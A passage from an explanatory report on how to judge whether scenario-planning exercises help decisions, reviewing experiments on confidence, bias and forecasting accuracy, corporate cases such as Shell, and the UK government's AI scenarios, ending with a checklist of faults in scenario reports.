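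In the annex, the Office mostly explains what each new scenario is meant to show, without identifying evidence that ruled out the old one. This omission matters most for Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which developers released highly capable open-source models. The Office merged it into Take-Off because the two overlapped, but in Take-Off the United States controls access to the best systems, so the 2026 set has no future in which the most capable AI is also widely available. The lag between open and private models had narrowed, whereas a growing lag would have been a good reason to drop that future.

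## Judging whether a scenario exercise helped

An organisation can't judge whether a scenario exercise helped by checking whether the scenarios came true. Only one of the region's four scenarios can happen, however well the planners do their job. If the region spread the developer's repayments over more years because of Glut, and Boom came instead, it would have paid for protection it turned out not to need. The decision could still have been right, just as house insurance can be worth buying in a year without a fire.

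### What success could mean

Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013), in *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop*, compare scenarios to wind tunnels in which an organisation tests its strategy. On this view the main product is a strategy that can withstand an uncertain environment, with learning and changes in managers' thinking as further benefits. Other planners hope for less overconfidence, quicker reactions or a shared vocabulary. The region could check for each of these if it kept the right records:

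| Possible benefit | What the region could record |
|---|---|
| Better decisions | The loan terms each adviser recommends before and after the exercise, with reasons |
| Less overconfidence | Whether about 80 per cent of outcomes fall inside the ranges that advisers were 80 per cent sure of |
| Faster reactions | The time between a signpost appearing and the region acting on it |
| Shared language | Whether advisers describe Glut in the same way when someone asks them separately |

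The region would learn very little about whether the exercise helped from how the loan turns out. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that too many other things influence the outcome of a decision. Even if scenario planning raised the share of loans repaid from 70 to 80 per cent, a large improvement, a researcher would need about 290 loans made with scenarios and 290 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers have therefore mostly studied what people believe and choose soon after an exercise.

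### Experiments on confidence and bias

When Phadnis and colleagues reviewed the literature, they found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all of them with students.

In the earliest study, *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker asked MBA students for ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as profit margin or market share. The students chose strategic issues they knew about, and their ranges widened after they worked with scenarios. For example, a student might have widened a profit margin forecast from 8 to 12 per cent to 5 to 15 per cent. This is an improvement only if the original range was too narrow. The study also had no control group, so thinking about the question for longer might have had the same effect.

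By contrast, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that psychology undergraduates who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. The students forecast such things as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the control group or the students' unfamiliarity with the subjects might explain why the findings conflict.

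Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. An adviser with this bias might approve a loan with a 70 per cent chance of repayment but reject one with a 30 per cent chance of default. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. Such ratings can be badly wrong, as when the programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed.

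Phadnis and colleagues then ran three experiments with people who plan or use freight transport for a living. A state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency each held a one-day workshop to assess investments over the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping a similar mix of companies and public bodies in every group. The experts gave their views before seeing any scenario, after working on their assigned scenario, and after hearing how the investments fared in all of them.

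| | State transport department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Investments assessed | 16 | 15 |
| Pairs of answers, before and after all scenarios | 343 | 285 |
| Answers that changed | 55% | 69% |
| Confidence before | 46% of answers "highly certain" | 81.1% on average |
| Confidence after | 46% of answers "highly certain" | 81.4% on average |

Most answers changed, but total confidence hardly moved because increases and decreases cancelled out. The changes tended to follow the scenario each expert had worked on. At the port, 47 per cent of all changed answers became more favourable, but this rose to 63 per cent when the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario.

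The most confident experts seemed harder to influence. After working on one scenario, they changed about 36 per cent of their answers at both sites, while less certain experts changed 73 per cent at the transport department and 76 per cent at the port. However, experts who were already certain could not become more certain. If half of the changes among the less certain were increases in confidence, this limit would explain nearly all of the difference. Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge that the study's design may have affected this result, so the result is weak evidence that confident people resist scenarios.

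The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts chose among four ways of investing in 13 types of infrastructure, ranging from building specific projects to simply allocating money to each type. The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while support for the two most flexible options rose from 20 to 34 per cent.

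This is the most encouraging finding for planners who want to keep their options open, but it has several weaknesses. The questionnaire identified the more flexible options, there was no control group, and the experts were not accountable for their recommendations. The researchers also treated all 351 answers as independent in their statistical test, although each expert gave 13 of them. Flexibility can also cost too much. In the earlier example, the region's optimistic adviser would rather lend at once than pay a fee of 1 to decide in 2030.

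### Whether scenarios make forecasts more accurate

Philip Tetlock tried scenario exercises on political experts and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, he asked them to imagine how Canada might break up and how Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent, because each new story made another outcome seem more likely without making the others seem less so.

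If the region's treasurer multiplied such probabilities by the loss in each cell, and the excess was spread evenly, she would overstate the expected loss by 58 per cent. Dividing every probability by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 per cent, but it would not correct the experts' views about which outcomes were more likely. Their forecasts became less accurate because they raised the probabilities of events that did not happen. Open-minded specialists, whom Tetlock calls foxes, made the largest errors. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, dismissed the strange possibilities, so their forecasts suffered less.

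Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to make forecasts less accurate in that case. If Quebec had seceded, the same exercise might have seemed to improve them. A fair test needs many questions, covering both events that happen and events that don't.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) ran a test of that kind in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Their tournament, funded by an American intelligence research agency, began in September 2011. In its first year, they randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training, and scored them on 85 geopolitical questions. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid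 overconfidence. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes.

The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

Scenario training improved accuracy compared with no training, and probability training improved it more. The following scores are simple averages across forecasters who worked alone, alone with sight of others' forecasts, or in teams, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

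| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training seems to have helped mainly in the first week, when forecasters had the least information. Mellers and colleagues did not test that pattern separately, so it may partly be due to chance. They kept only probability training for the second year. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) later analysed four years of tournaments and found that less than an hour of training in probability judgement improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent.

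These are the best-controlled results, but the questions stayed open for an average of only 102 days. A scenario about AI in 2030 covers a much longer period, for which people have fewer comparable past events to draw on. The tournament also tested forecasts, not plans, and a plan can improve without any forecast becoming more accurate.

### Why the results differ, and what a divided group should do

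The researchers measured different kinds of confidence, and one can fall while the other rises. An adviser who thinks of a new way for AI companies to lose money may widen her range for their revenue, which Schoemaker would record as a fall in confidence. The same idea may also make her surer that the region should refuse the loan, which Phadnis and colleagues would record as a rise.

People's starting points probably matter too. Schoemaker thought scenarios worked by using one bias to offset another. The conjunction fallacy makes detailed stories seem too likely, which can counter people's habit of considering too few futures. Suppose an event has a 30 per cent chance, and a vivid story adds 15 points to everyone's estimate. Someone who began at 5 per cent moves to 20, closer to the truth, but someone who began at the correct 30 moves to 45.

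This could explain why open-minded specialists did worst in Tetlock's exercises, since they had already considered many futures and had less overconfidence to correct. It may also explain why scenario training helped in the tournament, because Mellers and colleagues had warned forecasters not to overpredict change or assign probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. None of these experiments compared the same exercise with and without the warnings, so this explanation is a guess.

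With AI, nobody knows the true probabilities, so an organiser cannot tell whether a story is correcting someone's estimate or distorting it. A scenario exercise could even make two camps appear to agree when neither has learned anything. Suppose the two camps from the earlier example, which gave fast capability growth 60 and 5 per cent chances, both read persuasive stories about fast and slow growth:

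| | Before (fast / slow) | After the stories (fast / slow) | Fast growth, rescaled to a total of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First camp | 60% / 40% | 75% / 65% | 54% |
| Second camp | 5% / 95% | 45% / 97% | 32% |

The gap has shrunk from 55 points to 22, although nobody has presented new evidence. The organiser should therefore ask what changed each person's mind. Phadnis and colleagues suggest studying the reasons people give, because an exercise might improve someone's reasons without changing their choice.

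The organiser should also decide who works on which scenario. The experts at the port tended to adopt the view of an investment that their scenario supported, so if enthusiasts write Boom and sceptics write Bust, both may leave holding their original views more strongly. Random assignment avoids this, and asking people to work on the scenario they find least likely might challenge them more. Everyone should write down probabilities and a recommendation before the exercise and again after seeing the whole set of scenarios.

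A single workshop may also be too little practice. McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning* reports from the firm's experience that companies which rarely use scenarios lack the habits to use them well, and that managers who know the method often delegate it to subordinates. It also finds that overconfidence and neglect of unlikely events, which scenarios should reduce, can spoil the exercise itself. McKinsey advises companies on strategy, but its observations fit the mixed experimental evidence.

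### Companies that plan with scenarios

By 1981, 38 per cent of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning, according to a survey that Phadnis and colleagues cite. This shows that managers found the method attractive, but not whether it made their companies more successful.

Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis looked for such an effect in a 2001 field study. As Phadnis and colleagues summarise it, companies that used scenario planning grew faster, earned a higher return on capital and were more profitable. But successful companies may be more likely to adopt the method, perhaps because they can afford planning staff.

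Self-selection can produce a large difference in returns between companies that use scenarios and those that don't, even if scenarios have no effect. Suppose 50 strong companies earn 15 per cent on their capital and 50 weak ones earn 5 per cent. If 30 of the strong companies and 10 of the weak ones use scenarios, the users earn 12.5 per cent on average and the non-users earn 8.3 per cent. To separate cause from selection, a researcher would need to compare similar companies before and after some of them adopted the method, or assign it at random. Companies often keep their planning secret, which makes either study difficult.

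Individual success stories raise the same problem. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how "Brave New World", a scenario about a deregulated global market, convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. The scenario apparently changed a decision, which most accounts can't show. But this is still an anecdote, as the article acknowledges, and it doesn't show that the investment was a good one.

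Shell's reputation rests on a stronger story of the same kind. Abdelwahed and colleagues give the favourable account, in which Shell's leaders had already worked through a scenario of disrupted oil supplies when the 1973 embargo came. That head start could have been very valuable, but to know how much Shell gained, somebody would have to estimate what it would have done without the scenarios.

There is good reason to doubt that Shell's scenarios helped as much as is often claimed. At most a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios at first, and the 1973 set was partly a forecast, so some of the credit belongs to the research behind it. A rival with the same forecast and no scenarios might have done equally well. Shell is also famous because its scenarios succeeded, and a company whose scenarios had missed the crisis would have had little reason to publicise them.

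Defenders of scenario planning can reply that a forecast is useless if managers ignore it, and that persuading even a third of the decision centres in such a large company would be an achievement. The episode is therefore decent evidence that scenarios can help managers take a forecast seriously, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much money scenarios make or save.

### Evidence from AI scenarios

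British officials have mostly described how they want departments to use the government's AI scenarios. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the Government Office for Science recommends six actions, including testing plans against each scenario and deciding what to monitor. It also recommends backcasting, in which a team chooses a desirable future and works backwards to find the steps that would lead there. The six actions do not include recording a department's plan beforehand and reporting what the department changed.

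The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the scenarios for its own use, but that does not show which health policy would have been different without them. Vice-President Vance read *AI 2027*, and share prices fell after Citrini's memo. These events show that scenarios attract attention, but not that they improve decisions.

The 2026 British set is too new to judge its effects fairly. The first set is easier to evaluate because officials have had it since 2023. An evaluator could ask each department that used the scenarios for one decision they changed, a dated draft from before the exercise, and the reason for the change. Departments that had not used them could supply drafts from the same period for comparison, since AI news would have changed many plans anyway.

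If departments used the scenarios as a common baseline, as the Office intends, they would find it easier to discuss AI, but they would also all be working from a set that omits some possibilities, such as fast AI progress combined with heavy losses for investors. An evaluator should therefore look for plans that failed to change as well as those that did.

### Faults to look for in an AI scenario report

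- **Nobody recorded the plan beforehand.** Phadnis and colleagues could see that most experts' answers had changed only because they had collected answers before the workshops. Average confidence would have hidden the changes.
- **Probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100 per cent.** Tetlock's experts reached 158 per cent after imagining how Canada might break up.
- **Participants' own ratings are the only evidence of benefit.** Meissner and Wulf's students rated their own decisions, and the programmers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether they had worked faster.
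- **The case for the method rests on famous or successful users.** The companies in the 2001 field study may have used scenarios because they were already doing well, and nobody knows what Shell would have done without them.
- **People worked only on the future they already expected.** At the ocean port, experts' views of an investment tended to follow the scenario they had worked on.
- **The authors recommend flexibility without giving its price.** Transport experts chose more flexible plans after seeing several scenarios, but the experiment did not show that those plans were worth their cost.
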